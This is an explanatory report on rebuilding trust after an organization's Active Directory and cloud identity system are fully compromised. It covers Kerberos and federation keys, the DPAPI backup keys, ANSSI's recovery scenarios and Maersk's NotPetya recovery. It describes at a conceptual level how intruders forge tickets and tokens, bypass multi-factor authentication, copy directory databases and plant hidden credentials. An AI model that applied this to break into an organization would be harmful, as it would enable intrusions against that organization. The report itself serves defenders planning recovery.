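# Rebuilding trust after total compromise of an organization's identity system

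## What an identity system does and what its total compromise means

An identity system is the set of servers and services an organization uses to establish who its people, administrators and machines are, and what each of them may do. In most companies, its core is Microsoft's Active Directory. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes Active Directory as the most widely used product of its kind. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* explains that an intruder with administrative control of an identity system can create, change and delete identities and their permissions. Recovery is difficult because the people doing the repairs also have to log in through the compromised system.

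The directory is a database with an entry for every user, group and computer on the network, along with the permissions that connect them. Domain controllers are the servers that hold copies of this database and check logins against it. Any of them can handle a login, and a change on one spreads to the rest. The users and machines that share a database form a domain, and domains that trust one another form a forest, in which control of one domain can give control of all. The consultancy Wavestone (2021) reports that it is not unusual for a large organization to have more than 100 domains or forests, because mergers and reorganizations bring in new ones and IT departments link them in the cheapest and quickest way.

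Most of these organizations also use cloud software. They manage access to it through a tenant, which is their own instance of a cloud identity service such as Microsoft's Entra ID (called Azure AD until 2023). Each tenant has its own users, applications and settings.

### One login, from the laptop to the cloud

When an employee logs in, her laptop derives a key from her password, encrypts the current time with that key and sends the result to a domain controller. The directory stores the same key in her entry, so the controller can decrypt the message and verify that she knows the password without the password crossing the network.

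The controller then sends back a ticket-granting ticket, a small file containing her name and group memberships. It serves as proof that she has logged in and lasts ten hours by default. The protocol is Kerberos, and controllers encrypt and decrypt these tickets with a secret called the krbtgt key. Microsoft's *Key Distribution Center* explains that when an administrator creates a domain, the system creates an account named krbtgt with a random password, and every controller in the domain derives the key from that password. The employee cannot read or edit her own ticket, but any controller can.

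When she opens a folder on a file server, her laptop presents the ticket-granting ticket to a controller and gets a second ticket, valid only for that server. The controller encrypts the second ticket with the server's own key, so the server can decrypt it, read her name and groups, and let her in without needing to contact the controller.

Then she opens her email, which is in the cloud. The cloud service has no krbtgt key and cannot read Kerberos tickets. It relies instead on federation, in which one system accepts logins that another has verified. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) explains that federation lets an organization use the login systems it already owns for resources elsewhere. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual sequence.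 The cloud service redirects her browser to her company's identity provider, often Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). The identity provider authenticates her and issues a token, a short statement of who she is, which service the token is for, when she logged in and how long the token is valid. It signs the token with its token-signing key. Her browser carries the token back, and the cloud service checks the signature with the matching public key before it opens her mailbox.

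Weinert (2020), in *Understanding "Solorigate"'s Identity IOCs*, compares signing in through an identity provider to entering a theatre. The identity provider is the box office, the token is the ticket, the signature is the hologram printed on it, and the application is the usher who checks the hologram. Microsoft 365 sign-in involves two identity providers in sequence. The company's server issues a token to Entra ID, which then issues its own token to the mail application.

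| Step | Secret | Where it sits | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to a domain controller | Key derived from the employee's password | The directory | Log in as that employee until she changes her password |
| Ticket-granting ticket | krbtgt key | The directory | Make tickets for anyone in the domain |
| Ticket for one server | That server's or service's own key | The directory and the server | Make tickets for that one service |
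| Token for the cloud | Token-signing key | The federation server, or a hardware module | Make tokens for anyone, for every application that trusts the identity provider |

According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the most common way to connect Active Directory to Entra ID is to copy password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords) into the cloud, so that Entra ID checks the password itself. Sign-in then doesn't depend on a token-signing key held by the company, but the server that copies the hashes holds the credentials of one account that can read every password hash in the directory and another that can create cloud users and set their passwords.

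### Why a stolen signing secret is worse than a stolen password

A stolen password gives an intruder one person's access, and it stops working when that person changes it. An intruder with the krbtgt key can forge a ticket-granting ticket in any name and with any group memberships, working on their own computer with no connection to the victim's network. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that such tickets sometimes name users who do not exist, and that Mimikatz, a popular tool for forging them, gives them a lifetime of ten years by default. The intruder still has to present the forged ticket to a domain controller to use it, but the controller will usually accept it because the right key decrypts it.

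Resetting every staff password does not stop a forged ticket from opening the file server, because a ticket stands for a login that has already happened and the system does not check the password again. Replacing the krbtgt key stops it. This takes two resets because domain controllers keep accepting the previous key.

The token-signing key has the same property in the cloud, where it also lets an attacker bypass multi-factor authentication. The identity provider checks the second factor and records in the token that it did so, but an attacker who forges a token can include that record without any check. As a partial defence, an organization can configure Entra ID to require its own second factor whatever the token contains.

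The underlying weakness of these systems is that they are stateless, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid classify them. The token contains everything the application needs, so the application never has to check with the identity provider that the login took place. This lets one identity provider serve hundreds of applications in different companies, but it also makes a good forgery hard to notice. Forged tokens can leave traces, although Microsoft has written that they leave none. Weinert, also writing for Microsoft, lists several that its staff found, including tokens valid for exactly 40 hours and tokens that arrived before their own stated time of issue, but a forger who reads the list can avoid most of them.

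Sometimes the stolen key does not belong to the victim. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a case in which intruders held a cloud vendor's signing key for its commercial customers. The vendor's enterprise and government systems should have rejected tokens signed with that key, but they accepted them. The intruders took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency, which could not have fixed the problem by working on its own directory.

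### Copied keys and used keys

Whether the intruder copied a key or only used it in place matters a good deal. If the token-signing key is in ordinary storage on the federation server, an intruder who controls the server can copy it. *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes how the security firm Mandiant extracted such a key during an authorized test. Mathew advises defenders to treat the key as compromised as soon as anyone gains SYSTEM access, the highest level of privilege on a Windows machine.

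The alternative is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key. The server sends the module a token and gets back a signature, so the key stays inside. The NIST draft would require HSMs for US federal systems in the highest impact category. But a module signs for whoever holds the right credentials. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* points out that an intruder who can run code on the server, or who finds its credentials for the module, can have the module sign anything.

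The repair depends on whether the intruder copied the key or only used it. A copied key stays dangerous after the intruder has lost all other access, until the organization re-keys, which means replacing the secret and making everything that accepted the old one refuse it. If the intruder only used the key, cutting off access to the module stops the forging, but tokens already signed remain valid until they expire, and the intruder chose the expiry date. Defenders who cannot establish which happened have to assume the key was copied.

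An intruder with administrative rights on one ordinary domain controller can get the krbtgt key, because every such controller stores it in the directory's database file. The intruder can copy that file together with the part of the Windows registry needed to decrypt it, or pose as another controller and request the secrets through the process controllers normally use to copy data to each other. The Australian Signals Directorate treats either event as complete compromise of the domain. A backup of a domain controller carries the same risk because it contains the same file, and it is often easier to reach.

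An HSM also does not protect the list of keys that the cloud tenant trusts. Weinert found that intruders in some tenants had registered their own federation server, under a name that differed from the real one only by a letter O in place of a zero. One explanation he offers is that an HSM had kept them from getting the real key.

### Destroyed, copied, altered

An identity system can suffer three kinds of damage, and a repair for one can leave another untouched or bring it back.

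Destruction is the easiest form of compromise to recognize, because nobody can log in. NotPetya, malware that spread in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, irreversibly scrambled the disks of Windows machines. It destroyed all but one of the domain controllers at the shipping company Maersk, and the company's recovery depended on the one that survived.

A directory keeps working normally after an intruder copies its secrets. Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromises* (2020) describes how the intruders in the SolarWinds attacks, discovered in December 2020, entered through malicious code in Orion, a network-management product, and then took some victims' token-signing keys. They forged tokens in the names of privileged users and read cloud email while the victims' staff logged in as usual.

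Alteration means that the directory or the tenant now contains something the intruder put there, such as an extra administrator, a changed permission or a new password on an old application. Applications in a tenant have their own identities, called service principals. Weinert found that the SolarWinds intruders liked to add credentials to existing service principals that already had the access they wanted and heavy traffic to hide in, such as those of mail archiving software.

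A company that has lost its directory needs a known-good copy, one that demonstrably predates the intrusion or was out of the intruder's reach. If the intruder also copied the directory's secrets, restoring that copy may put the stolen keys back into service. Replacing the keys solves that problem, but it does not remove an administrator account that the intruder created, which will receive new tickets under the new key. Comparing domain controllers will not expose the account, because they replicate changes to one another. The company has to find and remove the account, restore a copy from before it existed, or start a new directory.

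A single attack often does several kinds of damage. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* describes a case in which intruders at a manufacturer harvested credentials from many machines, logged in to a domain controller as an administrator, tampered with antivirus settings and created two new administrator accounts. They then tried to encrypt the network from the controller. Microsoft's software blocked two of the accounts they were using, so they continued with one they had kept in reserve. Microsoft reports that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. That figure comes from a vendor describing its own product, but it suggests that a serious ransomware attack normally includes loss of the directory.

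That spare account is one form of persistence, which is anything an intruder leaves behind to get back in. An intruder may return periodically to copy the database and collect the new passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that capable intruders stay inside a directory for months or years.

### The trusted core

Domain controllers are only part of what has to be repaired. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI uses the term "trusted core" for all the resources whose compromise could give an intruder extensive control of the whole information system. The term is close to Microsoft's Tier 0. ANSSI's *Trusted Core* (2026) gives a procedure for finding it. Defenders first list the few machines that central management depends on, usually the domain controllers. They then add whatever legitimately manages those machines and whatever an intruder could probably use to take them over.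 They repeat this for each addition until the list stops growing, and shorten it by removing unneeded permissions and avoidable weaknesses.

The resulting list tends to be longer than people expect. For an organization that runs on Active Directory, ANSSI's list includes the administrators' own workstations, the servers that distribute Windows updates, the certificate and federation servers, storage for unencrypted backups, and the consoles that control antivirus and backup agents. It also includes the hypervisors, the machines that run virtual servers, because whoever administers a hypervisor can normally read the disk of any domain controller on it. If the organization uses cloud services, the tenant's administrator accounts need the same analysis. For recovery, evicting the intruder means removing their access to all of these systems, because an intruder who still controls the update server,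 for example, can compromise a clean domain controller again.

### Model weights behind the same login

These questions are unusually acute for one of an AI company's assets, its model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI describes them, in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, as sequences of numbers stored in a file. They are expensive to make, and anyone with access to the file can copy it.

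The identity system largely controls who can reach that file. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes the identity team's task as building the access systems that protect model weights, customer data and critical systems. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI's research clusters use Entra ID for authentication and another system on top of it to grant researchers temporary access. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems and that each person have to ask a coworker for temporary access, giving a reason.

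These controls are sensible against a stolen laptop or a dishonest employee, but most of them depend on the system correctly identifying who is making a request. An intruder who can forge logins may be able to pose as both the researcher who makes a request and the coworker who approves it, unless approval requires something a forged login can't supply, such as a signature from a physical key that the approval system checks itself. OpenAI already issues such keys to its staff, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key*, but a key that only the identity provider checks at login doesn't protect against a token that never passed through the identity provider. Limits on how much data can leave the network, which Anthropic lists alongside two-party authorization among its protections for weights, hold up better because they apply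 no matter who is logged in. However, an intruder who can forge the logins of the administrators who manage these limits may be able to change them.

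## Choosing between cleaning the directory, restoring it and starting a new one

An organization that has lost control of its directory can clean it by keeping the database and removing whatever the intruder put there, restore a copy made before the intrusion, or start a new forest and move its people and machines into it. None of these is needed if the intruder took over one file server and got no further. Because any of them can disrupt the whole organization for weeks, responders first need to establish that the compromise is total.

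### Evidence that the compromise is total

A case Microsoft published in 2026 shows how little time defenders may have. In June 2025 an intruder exploited a file-upload flaw in a public-sector organization's web server, gained SYSTEM access and ran Mimikatz to collect the credentials exposed on that machine. Within 24 hours the intruder used a privileged account to schedule a task on a domain controller. The task took a snapshot of the directory database and packed it into a file the intruder could read elsewhere. Microsoft judged that by then it was too late to prevent total compromise, because the account's first malicious action had exposed every credential in the directory.

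The intruder then gave an account access to all the organization's mailboxes. Weeks later they returned with new tools, got into at least 14 servers through reused passwords, and tried to steal the credentials of the server that synchronizes the directory with the cloud. Microsoft's software kept blocking the accounts they used, and the campaign stopped on July 28, 2025. Microsoft presents the case as a success for a new feature that blocks accounts whose credentials have probably leaked, before anyone abuses them. The feature may well have limited the damage, but it did nothing about the copied database, which contained the krbtgt key.

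A copied database is the clearest evidence of total compromise. *The Downfall Of Dpapi Top Secret Weapon*, an article from the incident-response firm Sygnia, lists traces to look for, including the use of Windows' own backup tools on a domain controller, log entries for a newly created database file, and requests for the directory's secrets from an account that doesn't belong to a domain controller. Finding none of these proves little, because an intruder can remove them. The intruder in Microsoft's case ran scripts to delete the traces of copying.

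An unexplained administrator account is nearly as serious, and it may not belong to an obvious group. ANSSI's *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0* (2025) lists the built-in groups whose members can take over a forest. The list includes backup operators because they can back up a domain controller and extract its secrets from the backup, and print operators because they can load a malicious printer driver onto one. An intruder can also add an account to such a group and remove it an hour later. Active Directory sets an attribute called admincount to 1 when an account joins a protected group, and does not set it back when the account leaves. Responders can therefore search for accounts with an admincount of 1 but no current membership in a protected group, and ask why each once had those rights.

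A stolen token-signing key is not by itself a reason to replace the directory, because it can't produce Kerberos tickets. But an intruder who controlled the federation server that held the key may also have reached the rest of the trusted core. The private keys of the organization's certificate authorities are more directly dangerous. ANSSI counts them among the secrets that can give an intruder control of Tier 0 if the directory accepts those authorities' certificates for login.

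Microsoft's *Total Identity Compromise* (2023) reports that intruders had already taken full control of Active Directory in most of the company's incident-response engagements that involved it.

### ANSSI's three scenarios

ANSSI's *The Keys to Decision-Making*, a short guide for executives, describes three recovery scenarios that differ in how quickly the organization needs to work again and how much it is willing to spend.

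The "Restore mission-critical services as quickly as possible" approach is for an organization that may not survive the outage. The organization restarts a few essential services, removes the attacker access that investigators have found and sets up a minimal trusted core. ANSSI warns that this does not fix the causes of the incident and that the organization's survival remains in doubt.

"Take back control" returns the whole information system to its earlier working state and secures the directory against the most common attacks. The organization remains at risk until it makes larger changes, such as better protection for its administrators.

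In "lasting control", the organization uses the disruption to redesign. Since it has to make major changes anyway, it also pays for a different security strategy.

ANSSI's technical guide turns these into 33 actions on the directory, 17 of which are included in the fast scenario. The table groups the most important actions.

| Action | Restore critical services | Take back control | Lasting control |
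|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the krbtgt key, administrators' passwords and the secrets shared with trusted domains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove permissions that lead to control of domain controllers or administrators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set up secure workstations for administrators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinstall all domain controllers and other Tier 0 machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secure the update servers, hypervisors and software agents that can control domain controllers | No | Yes | Yes |
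| Replace the key that generates service accounts' passwords | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deal with accounts that once had administrative rights | No | No | Yes |
| Keep administrators' credentials off ordinary machines | No | By training | By technical controls |
| Replace the DPAPI backup keys | No | No | No |

The most dangerous step the fast scenario leaves out is reinstallation. ANSSI points out that an intruder with a hidden program on one domain controller can compromise the directory again immediately after eviction. Replacing the krbtgt key does little to prevent this, because the new key is stored on the same controller. An organization that picks this scenario gains time but still has to do the remaining work, and should decide at the outset when to do it.

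The two fuller scenarios differ in only three of the 33 actions: the check on former administrators, the emergency password of each domain controller, and how administrators' credentials are kept off ordinary machines. The emergency password is hardly a difference, since ANSSI tells anyone who reinstalls a controller to give it a new one. Most of the extra cost of lasting control must therefore lie outside the directory. For the directory itself, the main choice is between the fast scenario and either of the others.

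ANSSI sketches how costs develop over time, using illustrative curves that are not based on figures. The fast scenario costs little at first but a great deal in the end, because the intruder returns and the organization has to repeat the work. Lasting control costs most at the start and pays off later. ANSSI also warns that failing to rebuild the trusted core properly usually leads to a cycle of compromise and repair that can last for months or years.

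### What cleaning and restoring leave in doubt

All three of ANSSI's scenarios keep the existing database. But Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* states that once an intruder has had privileged access to a domain controller, nobody can make the directory completely trustworthy again without a known-good backup or a record of every change the intruder made. Reinstalling every domain controller doesn't remove those changes, because the new controllers copy the database from the old ones.

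ANSSI deals with this by passing the database through an isolated intermediate controller, where staff clean it before any new controller receives it. They can only remove what they know to look for, and ANSSI says that its actions cover the paths attackers use most often. Microsoft asks whether the directory can ever be completely trustworthy, while in its most thorough scenario, ANSSI aims for a good degree of confidence. That may be enough for a manufacturer hit by ransomware, but a ministry whose intruder spent two years studying its directory has more reason to worry that staff missed a permission.

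Restoring a backup avoids the search for hidden changes if the backup predates them, but it loses every account, computer and permission added since the backup was made. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* advises choosing a backup from a few days before the failure, and notes that a more recent copy saves more work but is more likely to bring back something dangerous. That advice suits an attack that destroyed the directory on a known date, but it works poorly for a long intrusion because a copy from a few days earlier already contains the intruder's changes.

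Active Directory backups also expire once they are older than the period for which the directory keeps records of deleted objects. If the intrusion began before that period, no usable backup is safe to restore. An old backup can still help with cleaning, because responders can open it with a Microsoft tool, without restoring it, to see which administrators and permissions existed on that date. They then need to account for anything added since.

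Tim Beasley, who worked on Microsoft's recovery team, now leads incident response at Semperis, a company that sells Active Directory recovery. In Semperis' *Rapid Identity Recovery*, he describes a case in which responders restored the same forest eight times. Much of the trouble came from backups that reintroduced the malicious code. Conventional backups copy a domain controller's whole operating system, including anything hidden in it. Beasley recommends backing up the directory separately and restoring the latest copy onto a fresh system. This removes malware in Windows but preserves any account the intruder created, so his team also examines and cleans the restored directory in isolation before reconnecting it.

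A new forest escapes these problems only if the organization is strict about what it brings along. Microsoft suggests a small "pristine" forest, a sort of lifeboat for the most critical users and systems. Its rules are demanding:

- The old forest may trust the new one, but the new one must never trust the old.
- Staff create accounts afresh, because an old account can carry hidden permissions from an earlier identity.
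- Servers and workstations get new installations. Data can move across, but machines can't.
- An application that nobody can update and reinstall stays behind.

Following the last rule often takes the most time. In *Critical Confusion*, an article for the security training organization SANS, Brown estimates that a full migration takes from several days for a simple domain to several weeks or longer for a large one. He cites no cases, and the estimate looks optimistic for a company with a hundred linked domains.

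Given those costs, an organization may want to keep its directory if an outsider copied the database from a domain controller but did not use it to change the directory. According to Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, the organization may not need to restore or reinstall anything in that case, though it may need to reset the passwords of all users, computers, trusts and service accounts. However, the copied database also contains a set of keys that no password reset replaces.

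### What the DPAPI backup keys unlock

The Windows Data Protection API (DPAPI) encrypts sensitive data that programs save for a user. Chrome and Edge use it for saved passwords and cookies, Outlook for email passwords, and Windows for saved remote-desktop logins.

Suppose an employee lets her browser save a password. Windows protects the password with a random key that belongs to her and is stored in a file in her user profile. Microsoft calls this a master key, but "user key" describes it better. The file holds two encrypted copies of the user key. Her login password decrypts one, and the domain's DPAPI backup key decrypts the other.

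The second copy exists in case she forgets her password. If an administrator gives her a new password, it cannot open the copy that Windows encrypted under the old one. Her laptop therefore sends the second copy to a domain controller, which decrypts it and returns the user key. The laptop then encrypts the key under the new password. Without the second copy, she would lose everything she had saved whenever the help desk reset her password.

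The backup key is a pair of 2,048-bit RSA keys. The public half is in every user's profile, so any laptop can make the second copy by itself. The private half is in the directory and therefore on every ordinary domain controller. Active Directory generates the pair when an administrator creates the domain and never changes it.

Anyone who has the private half of a domain's DPAPI backup key can decrypt the DPAPI data of any user in the domain, even after that user's password changes, according to Microsoft's *DPAPI backup keys on Active Directory domain controllers*. Microsoft doesn't support any way to rotate these keys. If someone steals them, it recommends creating a new domain and moving the users there, because the thief probably had administrative control of the old domain and may have left other ways in.

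Restoring an old backup doesn't help, because it contains the same keys. Fuchs (2025) points out in *DPAPI Backup Key Compromised* that they haven't changed since the domain was created.

The thief can't use the backup key without the encrypted data and the file that holds the user's key, both of which are normally on the user's machine or on a server that stores profiles. An intruder who has lost all access can therefore decrypt only what they copied earlier. If they get back in, however, even limited access becomes valuable. Sygnia has seen badly configured networks in which any user could read other users' encrypted files.

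### Would rotating the keys be enough?

*DPAPI Backup Key Compromise Pt. 1* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, gives three reasons why the domain would not be safe even if someone built a proper rotation tool.

The way DPAPI stores its keys makes a compromised directory hard to clean. A new backup key protects only the user keys that Windows creates afterward. Existing user keys still have a copy encrypted under the stolen backup key. To fix this, a tool would have to decrypt and re-encrypt every user key of every user on every machine, and a mistake could destroy data or leave some keys exposed.

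The intruder may also have decrypted some user keys already, and changing the backup key does not affect those. Defenders would have to find everything that each stolen user key protects and re-encrypt it under a different key. SpecterOps considers this close to impossible, because DPAPI keeps no list of what it has encrypted and the data is scattered over thousands of profiles.

The remaining reason, which Microsoft gives, is that whoever took the backup key had the powers of a domain administrator for some time and could have changed anything, including the logs that would show the changes.

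SpecterOps calls this last argument the strongest, and I think that is right, but the argument has little to do with DPAPI.

It applies equally to an intruder who took the krbtgt key, which Microsoft does support replacing. Applied consistently, it would require every organization that has lost a domain controller to move to a new domain.

The two arguments about old data apply only to DPAPI, but a new domain doesn't undo that leak either. If the intruder has decrypted an employee's saved password for a payroll service, the password works until she changes it there, whichever domain she logs in to. A new domain does give everyone new profiles and new keys, but staff lose much of that advantage if they copy their old profiles across and keep the same saved passwords.

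An organization also can't easily escape the problem by showing that nobody took the backup keys. Brown notes that Microsoft gives separate guidance for a compromised domain and for stolen DPAPI keys, but he doubts the distinction matters much in practice, because the keys are in the same database that intruders copy to get passwords. He concedes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often intruders take the keys. Fuchs, of the incident-response firm InfoGuard, advises treating any breach of a domain administrator's account as theft of the backup keys until someone proves otherwise.

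### The case for keeping the old forest

In practice, responders usually repair the existing directory, even though Microsoft's advice on DPAPI, taken literally, would require a new domain after most of the incidents its own responders handle. In its account of the 2025 intrusion, Microsoft says that returning an identity system to a trusted state usually involves steps such as replacing the krbtgt key, cleaning up group policies and checking permissions, all ways of repairing an existing directory. Beasley, who has worked on more than 300 engagements at Microsoft and Semperis, says that an organization can recover with its existing Active Directory 99.9% of the time, and that he can hardly think of a reason to start from nothing.

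His employer sells that kind of recovery, and the figure is his impression as a practitioner. It also concerns only getting a clean, working directory back, and an intruder could still hold the DPAPI backup keys after that. Still, his experience is good evidence that organizations rarely need a new forest to start working again. Microsoft's lifeboat allows for the same order of work, since critical users can move to a small new forest while the old one keeps running and gradually empties.

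Sygnia offers a method for replacing the backup key, but Microsoft doesn't support it. An administrator generates a new backup key, stores it in the directory beside the old one, marks it as preferred and restarts every domain controller. A script then runs for each user, setting aside the old public key in the user's profile and making Windows create a new user key. Windows encrypts a second copy of that user key with the new backup key. Without the script, users switch over as their current keys expire, which takes up to 90 days. The old backup key has to stay in the directory, or users who forget their passwords will lose the data encrypted under their old keys.

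This method stops the stolen backup key from opening user keys that Windows creates afterwards, but it isn't the full remediation Sygnia advertises. Existing user keys remain tied to the old backup key, as SpecterOps objects and Sygnia's own explanation makes clear. Employees therefore need new user keys before they change their saved passwords. Otherwise, Windows protects the new passwords with keys that the intruder can still open. Once the passwords are changed in that order, the old ones are worthless and the intruder can't read the new ones, as long as the program that saves them doesn't keep using an older encryption key of its own.

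Fuchs recommends replacing the key as a stopgap while the organization plans a new domain. He warns that it is easy to miss laptops that are off the network and service accounts that seldom log in, and that an error with the old key can permanently destroy data. Replacing the key also doesn't remove other backdoors. SpecterOps accepts that moving to a new domain may not be feasible for larger organizations, and announced a second article on partial measures.

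### Which option the evidence favours

For most organizations, it makes sense to repair or restore the existing directory first, replace every secret they can, and treat a new forest for their most critical assets as a second project. The case for moving everyone to the new forest is stronger when the intrusion is older, because the attackers have had more time to make hidden changes and fewer backups predate the intrusion. The table combines the guidance above, but its last column is a judgment that no agency has endorsed as a rule.

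| Kind of damage | Age of the intrusion | Known-good copy | Secrets that cannot be replaced | Option favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed, with no sign of copying or alteration | Days, with a known start | Yes | No sign of theft | Restore the copy |
| Destroyed | Any | None | Lost with the directory | Start a new forest, since there is nothing left to clean |
| Copied, with complete logs that show no alteration | Days or weeks | Not needed | DPAPI backup keys stolen | Keep the directory, replace all other secrets and add a new DPAPI backup key |
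| Altered | Known, and shorter than the life of a backup | Yes | Probably stolen | Restore in isolation, replace all other secrets and add a new DPAPI backup key |
| Altered | Unknown, or older than every usable backup | None | Probably stolen | Clean the directory with all domain controllers reinstalled, then build a small new forest for critical systems |
| Altered by a capable intruder who is likely to return | Months or years | None | Stolen, with too many saved passwords to change | Start a new forest, move everyone and retire the old one |
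| Any, where the organization may not survive the outage | Any | Any | Any | ANSSI's fast scenario, with a date already set for the fuller work |

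## Restoring a destroyed directory from one surviving copy

On June 27, 2017, NotPetya destroyed Maersk's directory, and the company rebuilt it from a single domain controller that happened to be switched off. Maersk has talked about the attack more openly than most victims, so the recovery can be followed almost day by day, but the accounts disagree on several points.

Adam Banks ran Maersk's technology during the attack and has since described it at several conferences, so his accounts are first-hand. Andy Powell, who spoke about the attack in December 2019, became Maersk's security chief only in June 2018, so he must have learned the story from colleagues. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), by Andy Greenberg, relies on current and former staff, many of them anonymous, including people who worked on the rebuild.

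### How one login reached every controller

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. According to WIRED, a finance executive at Maersk's Ukrainian operation had asked for it to be installed on a single computer in Odessa. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, says this computer downloaded the malicious update on June 22. NotPetya then lay dormant for five days.

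On June 26, a domain administrator logged on to a Maersk server that was due to move to the cloud, made a full inventory and logged off, as Banks explains in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019). That left the administrator's credentials where malware could collect them. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes a tool inside NotPetya, similar to Mimikatz, that gathered credentials from an infected machine so the malware could use them on others. The first credentials it found at Maersk gave it control of the whole domain.

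On domain controllers and other servers, NotPetya also queried the service that assigns network addresses, which gave it a list of more machines to attack. Banks says the malware infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes, by which time it had basically run out of targets. Encrypting them took about an hour.

NotPetya could also spread through a flaw in Windows, but Banks says Maersk had patched that flaw. The patch didn't help against a valid administrator's login. He guesses that the attack would have hit only 400 or 500 machines if Maersk had given its administrators their rights for limited periods, as a payments company where he used to work did.

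### Why 150 domain controllers were not a backup

Maersk's staff soon found backups of almost all their individual servers, between three and seven days old, but could not find a backup of any domain controller. WIRED reports that the company had about 150 domain controllers, which copied their data to one another, and had relied on each one to serve as a backup for the others.

This arrangement, called replication, works well when a disk fails or a data center floods, because the other controllers keep working. But the controllers must be switched on and connected to one another, and Maersk's also all accepted the same administrator's login, so the attack that destroyed one could destroy them all.

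Replication also keeps no history. If an administrator deletes a thousand users by mistake, every controller soon loses them too. A backup has to preserve an earlier state and be stored where someone with a stolen administrator login can't reach it. The controller that survived at Maersk met both conditions by accident, because a power cut had taken it off the network and stopped it from receiving changes.

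Without a directory, the other backups were of little use. "If we can't recover our domain controllers, we can't recover anything," one employee remembers thinking. A restored file server still needs a directory to check logins. It also records permissions using identifiers that the old directory assigned, which wouldn't match any users in a new one.

Powell describes the loss slightly differently in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). He says NotPetya took out both the primary and the backup Active Directory systems, and that its makers designed it to destroy online backups. His account agrees with WIRED's if by backup systems he meant the other controllers.

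### Ghana or Lagos

WIRED reported that the surviving controller was in Ghana. Administrators in Britain telephoned hundreds of colleagues around the world before they found it. The Ghana office's connection was so slow that sending the several hundred gigabytes would have taken days, and nobody there had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

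In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks says the controller was in Lagos, where a 48-hour power cut had taken it offline. He says the local administrator removed the drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected both the administrator and the drive. Powell also says the controller was in Lagos, but The Daily Swig reports from his talk that the server and its custodian flew first class on the next scheduled flight. Dark Reading reports that the server went to Copenhagen.

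Later retellings don't settle which version is correct. The Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) repeats the Ghana version but takes much of its account from WIRED.

Banks was in charge and spoke on the record, but he was speaking eight years later, and other details in the 2025 article are unreliable. The article says everyone had left the Copenhagen office by 11 a.m., which is roughly when the attack began on Idaho National Laboratory's timeline. It also says 65% of Maersk's systems were on its own premises and 45% were in the cloud, which adds up to 110%. WIRED's sources spoke within about a year of the attack. Their version would explain why executives remember a drive arriving from Nigeria, whereas a controller in Lagos would not explain the Ghanaian employees without visas. These points slightly favour Ghana. All the accounts agree that one controller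 survived because of a power cut.

### The rebuild

Maersk ran the recovery from its IT offices in Maidenhead, west of London, with the consultancy Deloitte managing the work. Banks had already asked Microsoft for help with the encrypted PCs. He says Microsoft broke the encryption, but each of Maersk's tens of thousands of PCs needed separate treatment, so the company decided to reinstall everything. WIRED, however, reports that no key existed. Banks thinks reinstalling saved eight to ten days compared with waiting for antivirus companies to produce a remedy.

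Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019) gives a timeline of Maersk's recovery. In the first three days, Maersk investigated the malware, designed a new, stronger Windows installation, and retrieved the surviving copy of the directory. Between days four and nine, it rebuilt the directory and set up 2,000 laptops. All global applications were working within two weeks, and all laptops within four weeks.

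Much of the difficulty was in getting equipment and distributing software. Maersk confiscated all the computer equipment its staff had used before the attack, in case it infected the new systems, and employees bought laptops and Wi-Fi hotspots from shops in Maidenhead. Adam Banks, Maersk's head of technology, planned to send the new Windows installation to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead sent the installation over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks.

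Port operations came back first. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 terminals had stopped working, and they couldn't unload ships safely without the files that list each ship's cargo. Online booking took several more days. Until then, customers booked containers over WhatsApp, and staff taped paper documents to the containers.

Banks estimates that the surviving copy saved as much as four weeks. That gives a rough idea of how much extra time a company of this size would have needed to start a new forest during an outage.

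### Conflicting figures

The best-known figure comes from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said at Davos in January 2018 that the company installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for the whole technology estate. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* gives the official cost.

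| What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers | Banks, in Computer Weekly |
| Machines destroyed | 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers | Banks, in Computer Weekly |
| Machines reinstalled | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | Snabe, in Shepherd |
| Time to recover the directory | 9 days | Powell, in Dark Reading |
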